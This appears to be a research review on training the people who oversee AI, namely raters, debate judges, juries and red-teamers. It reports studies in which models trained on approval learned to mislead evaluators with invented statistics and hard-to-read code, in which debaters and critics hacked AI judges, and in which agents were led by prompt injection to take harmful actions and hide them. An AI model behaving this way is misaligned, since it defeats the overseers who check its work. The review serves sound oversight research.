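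### When the model learns from its raters

The model in these experiments did not learn from the people questioning it, whereas the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned from human approval, or from a close imitation of it. After that training, people accepted more of the models' wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in the other, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

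The evaluators practised on warm-up examples, and the researchers checked their skills by their error rates. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so the results did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators tried no less hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

The evaluators' comments help explain what went wrong. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations that evaluators found convincing. Evaluators of programs had often looked first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied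 more on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set.

A course based on the original model's mistakes would have gone out of date, much like lessons on spotting machine-written text. To update it, developers would need a way to find the new mistakes without relying on the same raters. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it is unclear how well people with better training would have resisted being misled.

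When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. Training raters might therefore help them catch more errors and also leave fewer weaknesses in their judgment for the model to exploit. However, the reward for correctness came from an answer key, which is more reliable than training can make raters.

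### The argument that better judges are not enough

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training can solve the problem for the hardest tasks, where there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a much more capable one. They consider selecting and training judges, designing better interfaces and using structured group deliberation, and conclude that these are "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

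Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. A frame-of-reference course in 1880 would have taught students to mark belief in the ether as correct. Physicists eventually changed their minds because of experiments, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers may not get the same chance, since wrongly judging a system safe could lead to disaster before anyone discovers the mistake.

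The argument is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning, not on any test of trained judges. Even if it is right, training could help without being sufficient. Today's models make many errors that an expert would recognise and an ordinary rater would miss, and frame-of-reference training is best suited to these.

The best reply, from the same paper, is that an oversight method can split a question that is too hard to judge as a whole into parts, which helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Training judges on the parts could then matter a great deal. If a conclusion depends on getting ten separate judgements right, and errors are independent, a judge who is right 90% of the time on each would get all ten right only 35% of the time. A judge who is right 98% of the time on each would get all ten right 82% of the time.

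Errors are often correlated, however. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe and together look like overwhelming evidence, even though they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. A judge who assessed every paper correctly could still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far safety research can be split into easier parts. They suggest testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, so that researchers can check the non-experts' verdicts against a reliable answer.

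## Judges of debates between AI systems

Debate is one way to split up a question that is too hard to judge as a whole. Two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge only has to decide the points they still disagree on. Several experiments since 2022 have tested whether this helps human judges. Most compared debate with other ways of informing a judge, so they provide more evidence about the method than about whether judges can be trained.

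### How the game works

Irving and Askell describe debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater wins only if the other loses. Developers can train a model to debate much as they would train it to play Go, by having the model play both sides many times and rewarding the winner.

A debate contains only a few of the arguments the debaters could have made. That may be enough for a judge, because a skilled debater won't waste a turn on an objection it expects its opponent to answer. The arguments the debaters choose are therefore some evidence about the ones they left out.

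Irving and Askell built a toy version of debate for people to play. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They argue by drawing rectangles on the hidden picture, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. In one game the liar says that a dog's floppy ear is a cat's pointed one, and the honest player replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be in an area that shows only brick. The honest player can force the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel can settle the dispute. The honest player usually won in informal play, but the judge could also have caught the liar by quickly demanding a lot of details, which would work much less well against an AI.

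### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. If a judge is biased but willing to change their mind once someone points out the bias, the honest debater has a strong incentive to point it out, and the verdict may then be unbiased. A judge who welcomes any evidence for what they already believe, and resists hearing that it is bad evidence, would reward a debater for producing more of it. With enough training, the debater would become very good at misleading that judge.

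They conjecture from this that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. If they are right, the value of training depends on how capable people already are. A small improvement could matter a great deal for judges just below the threshold and hardly at all for those far below it.

Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". They write that the zone between success and failure might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would often fall short.

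### The New York debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about old science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters could read the story and quote short passages from it. The judge asked the debaters questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to end the debate.

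The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

Consultancy is a harsh comparison because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, unlike an ordinary AI assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that forcing a consultant to defend answers it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case of what might happen when developers train a model on human approval.

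Judges also did no better with debate when GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants. They were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges caught it in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for one. It was a much weaker debater than current models, so this result is weak evidence about them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and use the best one. Human judges outperformed AI judges in every format the paper tested.

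#### Feedback and practice

The New York judges received more feedback than most raters do. They learned the right answer as soon as each session ended, and filled in a form about why they had been right or wrong. A leaderboard ranked them by average score. The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone badly.

Michael and colleagues did not report whether judges became more accurate with practice, so their study can't show that the feedback worked. The timing of the sessions also makes the effect of practice hard to infer. Debates between people began in February 2023, but consultancies began only in June and debates between AIs only in July. By then, some judges had months of experience and the group of participants had changed. If practice did help, it may have raised judges' accuracy more in consultancies than in debates, and the true advantage of debate would be larger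 than ten points.

Some of the tricks the judges learned work against GPT-4 but would fail against a model that lies more consistently. One tip from the group meetings was to ask an AI consultant for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending the wrong answer would sometimes give away the right one. Another was to ask it about the other answer. Advice to push a consultant for longer quotations seems more likely to stay useful, since it makes the judge less dependent on the consultant's honesty.

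#### Two perfect records

The best two judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them. They may be "superjudges", exceptional judges of the kind Irving and Askell hoped to find or train. If both were only average, with a true accuracy of 84%, the chance of getting all 36 right would be about 0.2%.

But these two judges were singled out after the fact for having the best results, and the best results in any group of judges will partly reflect luck. A judge who is right 84% of the time has a 25% chance of a perfect record over eight debates and a 4% chance over 18. With up to 19 people judging, one or two perfect records are not very surprising.

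The paper's statistical model estimates fairly small differences in skill between judges. In debates between people, it estimates that a typical judge was right about 86% of the time, compared with about 79% for a judge one standard deviation less skilled and 90% for a judge one standard deviation more skilled. Judges seem to have differed much more when questioning a GPT-4 consultant, although that estimate is based on only 76 sessions.

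Any real differences in skill between judges may have existed before the study began. Many of the judges had debated competitively for at least a year, one had studied Jewish legal argument for six years, and six were members of the research team. To credit the feedback, we would at least need evidence that the same people improved.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as their subject. People have prior opinions about it, whereas few have any about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. The researchers recruited 68 judges online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, and had GPT-4o argue about claims such as whether homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave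 a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped mainly by protecting correct beliefs. In the 140 consultancies where the consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

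The judges' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy. Even after debate, a judge with the same accuracy who reported 70% confidence every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.21. Both groups were most overconfident when they were most sure, a problem that calibration drills might reduce.

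Rahman and colleagues did not train their judges, so the difference in Brier scores is an effect of the debate format.

### Corrected beliefs are not judging skill

The most recent large experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people recruited online, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice.

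The table shows the share of correct answers at each stage. The two voting rows count group verdicts, and the other rows count individual verdicts.

| | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
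| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it is partly due to a starting score below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. For a group that size, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way, so 57.6% alone is not clearly better than guessing. The people who later discussed the question with others gained 11 points from reading the debate. That gain was not significant by itself, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

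#### The claim of transfer

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related subtopics. Suppose someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed reads a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for such aircraft or only supported research. They then answer a different question, about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate has corrected their general belief, they should be more likely to answer correctly.

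After the debate, 58.4% of people answered the related question correctly (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly different from chance. Carro and colleagues argue for transfer mainly because this figure is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the same question twice. But the interval for the difference between those two groups runs from −15 to +13 points. If the debate had taught people nothing about the related question, they would have scored about 50%, and the resulting gap of eight points would also fall inside that interval, so the experiment is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

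Even a clear result would have been about the transfer of knowledge, whereas overseers need judging skill to transfer. A person who learns that supersonic airliners flew can use that fact to answer other questions about supersonic airliners, but it does not make them any better at judging a debate about gene editing. To test judging skill, researchers would have to give people practice on some debates and then measure their accuracy on debates about other topics.

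#### Counting votes by confidence

Carro and colleagues grouped people's individual answers and compared a simple majority vote with one that gave more weight to confident people. The weighted vote had a final accuracy of 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with human judges.

Most of the improvement came from reading the debate rather than weighting the votes. Weighted and unweighted votes both gained 19.4 points, and the weighted vote was already 2.8 points ahead before anyone read the debate. The percentages fit 72 groups, so that lead amounts to two groups. Carro and colleagues also produced the votes by reanalysing answers they had collected for other purposes, so I would treat the advantage of weighting as a promising idea that needs its own experiment.

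Weighting answers by confidence has some independent support. Among people who judged a debate alone or before a discussion, 61.3% of final answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Higher confidence therefore went with higher accuracy, which is necessary for weighting to help. But only 27.6% of answers reached 85% confidence, and those were barely more accurate than the answers given with at least 75%.

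#### Evidence on the threshold

In the same study, Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which provides a rough test of the threshold conjecture. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The human judges improved, although they had started below all three models.

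So if there is a threshold, initial accuracy does not show which side of it a judge is on. The models may have already known many of the answers. If so, they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers to lose. People and models also differ in many ways besides ability. The results fit Irving and Askell's broader idea that debate can make some judges worse, but they don't provide a number that a training course could aim for.

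### What judges could learn

Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the reasons, allowing more than one per debate. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. In a third the judge ended the debate too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could correct the judge's latest reasoning.

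Only some of these mistakes call for training. Michael and colleagues point out that requiring judges to wait for one more round would keep them from stopping too soon. Training is better suited to helping judges notice arguments they would otherwise miss. In another 46% of the cases, an honest debater failed to use good evidence, which training judges would not fix.

The judges also needed better calibration. When they were at least 95% confident in a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring rule punished this. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round:

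score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who is right 88% of the time loses 0.53 points on average by reporting 88% confidence, and 0.81 by reporting 99%. A judge who immediately reports 50% loses exactly one point. The average judge lost 0.89 in debates between people and 1.24 in consultancies, so judges would have scored better in consultancies by immediately reporting 50%. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the consultancy loss, but a judge with the same accuracy who always reported 74% would have lost only 0.83 before that penalty. Michael and colleagues recommend giving future judges calibration training and continuous feedback.

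*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests another skill worth teaching: using criticism to reject bad solutions without rejecting more good ones. In the study, one AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions and rejected about as many good ones as they did without the critic.

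Elasky and colleagues found that a combination worked only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two combinations that failed, the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were not people. Still, human judges could easily fall into the same habit, and a course could have them practise testing objections, for example by running the input that supposedly breaks a program.

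None of these debate experiments randomly assigned judges to receive training or not. The claim that training improves debate judges therefore rests on analogy with forecasters, raters and others, and the size of any effect is still unknown. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write of alignment more broadly that people's judgements are critical at every stage, yet their cognitive and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined".

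### When debaters learn the judge's mistakes

The debaters in the human experiments did not learn from the judges' verdicts, apart from whatever the New York debaters learned during the experiment. If developers use debate to train models, the models will learn from every verdict. Judge hacking occurs when an AI system learns to exploit a judge's errors instead of being right.

An AI debater trained to persuade a judge could cancel much of the benefit of training the judge, because it can try many arguments and repeat whatever works. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of the false arguments a debater might make, and a course reduces this to 4%. The judge now makes less than half as many mistakes on arguments picked at random. But if the debater tries 50 different false arguments, each with an independent chance of succeeding, it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that fools the untrained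 judge and an 87% chance of finding one that fools the trained judge. Debate includes an opponent who can rebut such arguments, but an honest rebuttal only helps if the judge accepts it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems. They rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed throughout, judged its answer correct. They used an answer key only to monitor training.

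With no opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. That share also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

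However, the judge was too easily impressed by length, so in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. They think debate training probably leads the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

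When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the models hacked it faster, but a second round of argument made up for this. This gives some support to training judges, since the judge's ability clearly mattered. It also suggests that the ability a judge needs depends on the rules of the debate.

Even a stronger judge can be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with judges that reason before answering. Models trained with the reasoning judges learned to write adversarial answers, which earned much better marks from a separate, stronger judge and also scored well on a popular benchmark.

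All these judges were AI models. People might notice that a debater keeps using the same trick, and a developer can warn them about it. But human judges are too slow to score every practice debate, so Michael and colleagues expect developers to train an AI judge on human verdicts and have it score most of them. The AI judge would copy any mistake the human judges still made after training, and the debaters could then practise exploiting that mistake over many debates. Michael and colleagues therefore want people to keep checking the AI judge on new subjects and as the debaters improve.

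Psychologists already know of many mistakes in human judgment that a debater might find and exploit. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists several, including anchoring on a number and changing one's preference because of an irrelevant third option. If a course taught judges about anchoring, debaters might switch to introducing irrelevant options.

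### Juries

Recursive debate, in which the debaters keep breaking a problem into simpler ones, makes a judge's mistakes more dangerous. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes it as a way to judge more complex problems. But the judge may end up deciding a single small question on which the whole answer depends. Even if the judge is rarely wrong, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate to a question that the judge reliably gets wrong.

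Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse this risk in a 2026 paper on judge hacking in recursive debate. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and as arguing on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might prevent this. Voudouris and colleagues also stress that what matters is how a jury does on the worst claim a debater can steer it towards, not on an average one.

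The case for juries depends on jurors making different mistakes. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if they all make the same errors. When jurors are worse than chance, as most may well be on a question chosen to mislead people, independent errors make the majority vote less accurate than a single juror. Three jurors who are each right 45% of the time produce a majority that is right only about 43% of the time.

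Giving every juror the same training could improve each juror but weaken the jury. Suppose three jurors each independently fall for 20% of a debater's false arguments. About 10% of all the false arguments will fool at least two jurors and win the vote. If a course then teaches all three to rely on the same checklist, each might fall for only 12%, and testing them individually would suggest that the course had worked. But if all three fall for the same 12%, the share of false arguments that wins the vote rises from about 10% to 12%.

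But if all three jurors start out too impressed by long arguments, they already make similar errors, and teaching them all the same lesson would remove a shared weakness. Wen and colleagues' untrained evaluators shared many errors when they judged programs. Uniform training seems most useful for correcting a mistake that nearly everyone makes. The risk seems greatest when it replaces several effective methods with a single one. No one has tested this with human debate jurors.

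Carro and colleagues tested AI juries, comparing panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with panels that mixed models from three companies. They told some judges to start from a true general belief and the others from a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The uniform panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance.

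In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Adding more copies of the same model didn't help. The instructions for the mixed panels also gave the judges varied personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of diversity mattered. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

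Human groups gained nothing from discussion in the same study, as the table shows, so a developer could reasonably collect jurors' verdicts separately and count them. The developer could also teach different jurors different checks, then use debates on questions with known answers to measure how often jurors get the same questions wrong. The rate of shared errors deserves as much attention as each juror's accuracy, because a debater that needs a majority will exploit mistakes that jurors have in common.

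## Red-teamers who search for failures in models

Red-teamers write their own test cases, whereas raters and debate judges assess material that others have produced. Red-teamers then read each response, decide whether the system has failed, and adjust their approach. Developers want them to find many failures of different kinds, because an unexpected failure is more useful than a hundred versions of a known one.

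Red-teaming should be easier to learn than rating, because red-teamers often see within seconds whether an attempt has worked. However, much of what they learn concerns one model, and developers use their findings to fix that model. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to red-team training or no training and compared what they found. The evidence comes from crowd work, contests and simulations, and most of it is more informative about how hard the models were to attack than about how skilled the red-teamers were.

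### Differences between crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic. In 38,961 conversations, 324 American crowd workers tried to make AI assistants say harmful things. Anthropic suggested some topics but let workers choose their approach and did not define harm. At each turn, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. By their own ratings, they succeeded about 35% of the time.

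Roughly 50 of the workers carried out about 80% of the attacks. To compare workers' ability, Ganguli and colleagues used a model to score how harmless the assistant's replies were, and adjusted for which assistant each worker faced and how harmful the worker's aim was. Some workers were much more effective than others. Each worker faced randomly chosen assistants, so easier targets are unlikely to explain the gap.

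The better workers may have been more talented, tried harder or had relevant prior experience. They may also have learned on the job, but the analysis gave each worker a single skill level, so it could not show whether anyone improved.

Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and some reused one template with different words filled in. Judging workers by their number of attempts would have overrated those who did this.

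### Practice, and what happens when the model changes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions and hide them from the user. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded about 3% of the time. The success rate against each model stayed roughly constant throughout the contest, though it should have risen if people learn quickly from practice.

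This is weak evidence against learning, because the totals combine everyone's attempts. Individuals may have improved but moved on to harder scenarios, or less skilled people may have joined later. On several models, successes did become more frequent after a few thousand attempts, possibly because people were reusing approaches that had worked.

In another contest, results depended heavily on the task. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of 217 active participants completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% completed the last one. The last challenge had stronger defences, so participants could have become more skilled and still failed it.

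Knowledge of one system's weaknesses may be of little use against another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its expert red-teamers needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for one system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the other, where they had to discover a new weakness. They still succeeded both times, which suggests that some of their skill was general. AISI expects a novice would take far longer, but did not report a comparison.

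A change of model can also hide a gain from training red-teamers. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a version trained to be more resistant. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original and 11.7% with the hardened version, despite making more attempts per task. If a course doubled the workers' odds of success against the hardened model, they would succeed on about 21% of tasks. A developer who tested them on the original model before the course and the hardened one afterwards would see their success rate fall from 36% to 21%, and might conclude that the course had made them worse.

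Practising on a difficult model may prepare people better for new ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus. The experiment tested attacks rather than people, who can adapt an approach that fails, but someone who practises only on weak models might still learn little that works on strong ones.

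A difficult model gives beginners little to learn from. At the contest's success rates, a person would succeed about once in 200 attempts against Opus and once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. A course could start with easier models and move to harder ones, though no one seems to have tested this.

### Counting new findings

A red-teamer can get many successes from one idea. In the same contest, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The discovery was valuable because it worked so widely, but the developers learned about something closer to one weakness than 63.

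Researchers seldom measure this difference. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 87% reported a success rate, while only 14.5% measured the diversity of attacks. Rewarding success alone gives people a reason to repeat what worked before. Automated attackers can also fall into repeating past successes. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that, in one part of its experiments, 13.4% of new attacks most closely resembled an earlier success, compared with the 9.3% expected if an earlier attack's success had no effect on whether it was the closest match.

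Success and variety can conflict, as *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found with a program that rewrote prompts from the viewpoint of invented characters. These are averages across six target models:

| Characters | Success rate | Diversity (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert attacker | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| New expert attackers for different prompts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
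| New everyday users for different prompts | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The fixed expert was best at producing successes, and the everyday users produced the most varied prompts. But the diversity score only measures how many words the prompts share, so two prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words would count as varied.

Eleven working red-teamers also used the program in the study. They said it suggested directions they would not have thought of, and one said seeing examples helped them understand how to change their own prompts. But everyone first worked by hand for about ten minutes, then used a simpler tool, and then the full program for 30 minutes, so practice or extra time could also explain any improvement.

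Developers may soon need people more to think of new attacks than to produce many of them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges and found success rates of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% by hand. People chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker that substantially outperformed human red-teamers on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but cautions that this does not make the system better than people in general. Its attacks also seemed varied on inspection. However, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) concludes from work at Microsoft that people remain crucial.

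Comparing two people's findings gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose they work independently, one finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second person found a quarter of the first person's weaknesses, so that person's 15 may be a quarter of all the weaknesses. That would make 60 in total, of which the pair have found 30.

Suppose a course teaches both people the same techniques and the overlap rises from five to 12. The same calculation now gives an estimated total of 25 weaknesses, of which they have found 23. The search looks almost complete, although the pair have found fewer weaknesses than before. The calculation assumes that people search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Uniform training undermines the first assumption, just as it can make debate jurors' errors more alike.

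### Structured instructions

Instructions can direct red-teamers to areas they might otherwise neglect. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind exercise in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation from up to five elements. The instructions specified which rule to try to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to push, and what kind of use to imitate. The instructions also asked people to choose a topic in advance and, for some rules, named a demographic group to target.

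Because the program combined these elements at random, Weidinger and colleagues could see which combinations led to failures. The chatbot was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-white women, a pattern they did not see when they looked at race or gender alone. This finding is useful even if the instructions did not make anyone a better attacker.

The instructions steered people towards the intended subjects, but it is less clear that they broadened the search. Weidinger and colleagues took samples of conversations from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a 2023 contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, and sorted them into 20 themes. The three most common themes made up 56% of the STAR sample, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR's conversations were no more evenly spread across themes. The exercises also used different people and models,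 and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the methods experimentally.

Red-teamers who follow a plan closely can still leave some topics untested. The researchers also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged as going wrong. About 13% of these fell under a theme covering software and image analysis, but none of the STAR sample did. This may be partly because STAR's red-teamers could not upload files.

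The wording of instructions may matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had an AI model play the red-teamer in 22,500 attacks, using 45 sets of instructions adapted from five templates written for people. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the template included examples and 14.4% when it did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

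Examples are therefore worth testing in a course for people, but this experiment cannot show that they would help. It compared only five templates, which differed in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of examples or definitions. A definition of harm may also make AI models more cautious, an effect it might not have on human red-teamers. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies of people.

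### Deciding whether the model has failed

Fast feedback only helps if red-teamers interpret it correctly. They can see immediately that a model has answered, but they may not know whether the answer is harmful or even true.

People often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale the attackers had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a measure where zero is chance and one is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Attackers may judge their own work a little differently from other people.

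Automatic evaluators also disagree, especially about successful attacks. Wan and colleagues applied eight of them to the same 1,040 responses, which one of the researchers had labelled by hand. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 responses (89%), most of which were failed attacks. The 112 responses on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successful attacks.

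Evaluators disagree partly because they ask different questions. One may ask whether the model did what the attacker requested, and another whether the response could cause harm. A model that agrees to help with something dangerous but gives useless instructions has failed by the first standard but perhaps not by the second. A shared standard with worked examples, like those that help people rate employees, could reduce this disagreement among red-teamers.

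In STAR, two annotators explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were far apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Some disagreements were about whether a fictional story could break a rule, or whether an attacker who had tricked the chatbot was to blame. A developer could use these explanations to train new red-teamers.

STAR also tested whether members of a demographic group were better at finding or recognising content that targeted their own group:

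| | Members of the group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Attacks that made it break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Conversations that annotators judged to break the rule | 45% | 39% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it came mainly from hate speech. (The figure for other annotators is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables.) Personal experience seems to have affected how people judged the responses more than their ability to provoke harmful ones. There was no independent right answer, so group members may have noticed more harm or just been more willing to report it. They more often flagged indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark.

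Even people with relevant experience find some cases hard to classify. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes. Of these, 52 succeeded, 16 failed, and 14 were ambiguous. Participants also said the work took a lot of effort, so longer practice sessions might not be a good way to train them.

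Other failures take specialist knowledge to recognize. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can tell whether code works may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of fields such as law, history and ethics. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported red-teaming language models with experts from outside computer science. A red-teamer who mistakes a dangerous medical error for sound advice will probably abandon a line of attack that was working. An expert's verdict on a few such cases might teach them more than another hour of practicing alone.

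## How to measure whether training made an overseer better

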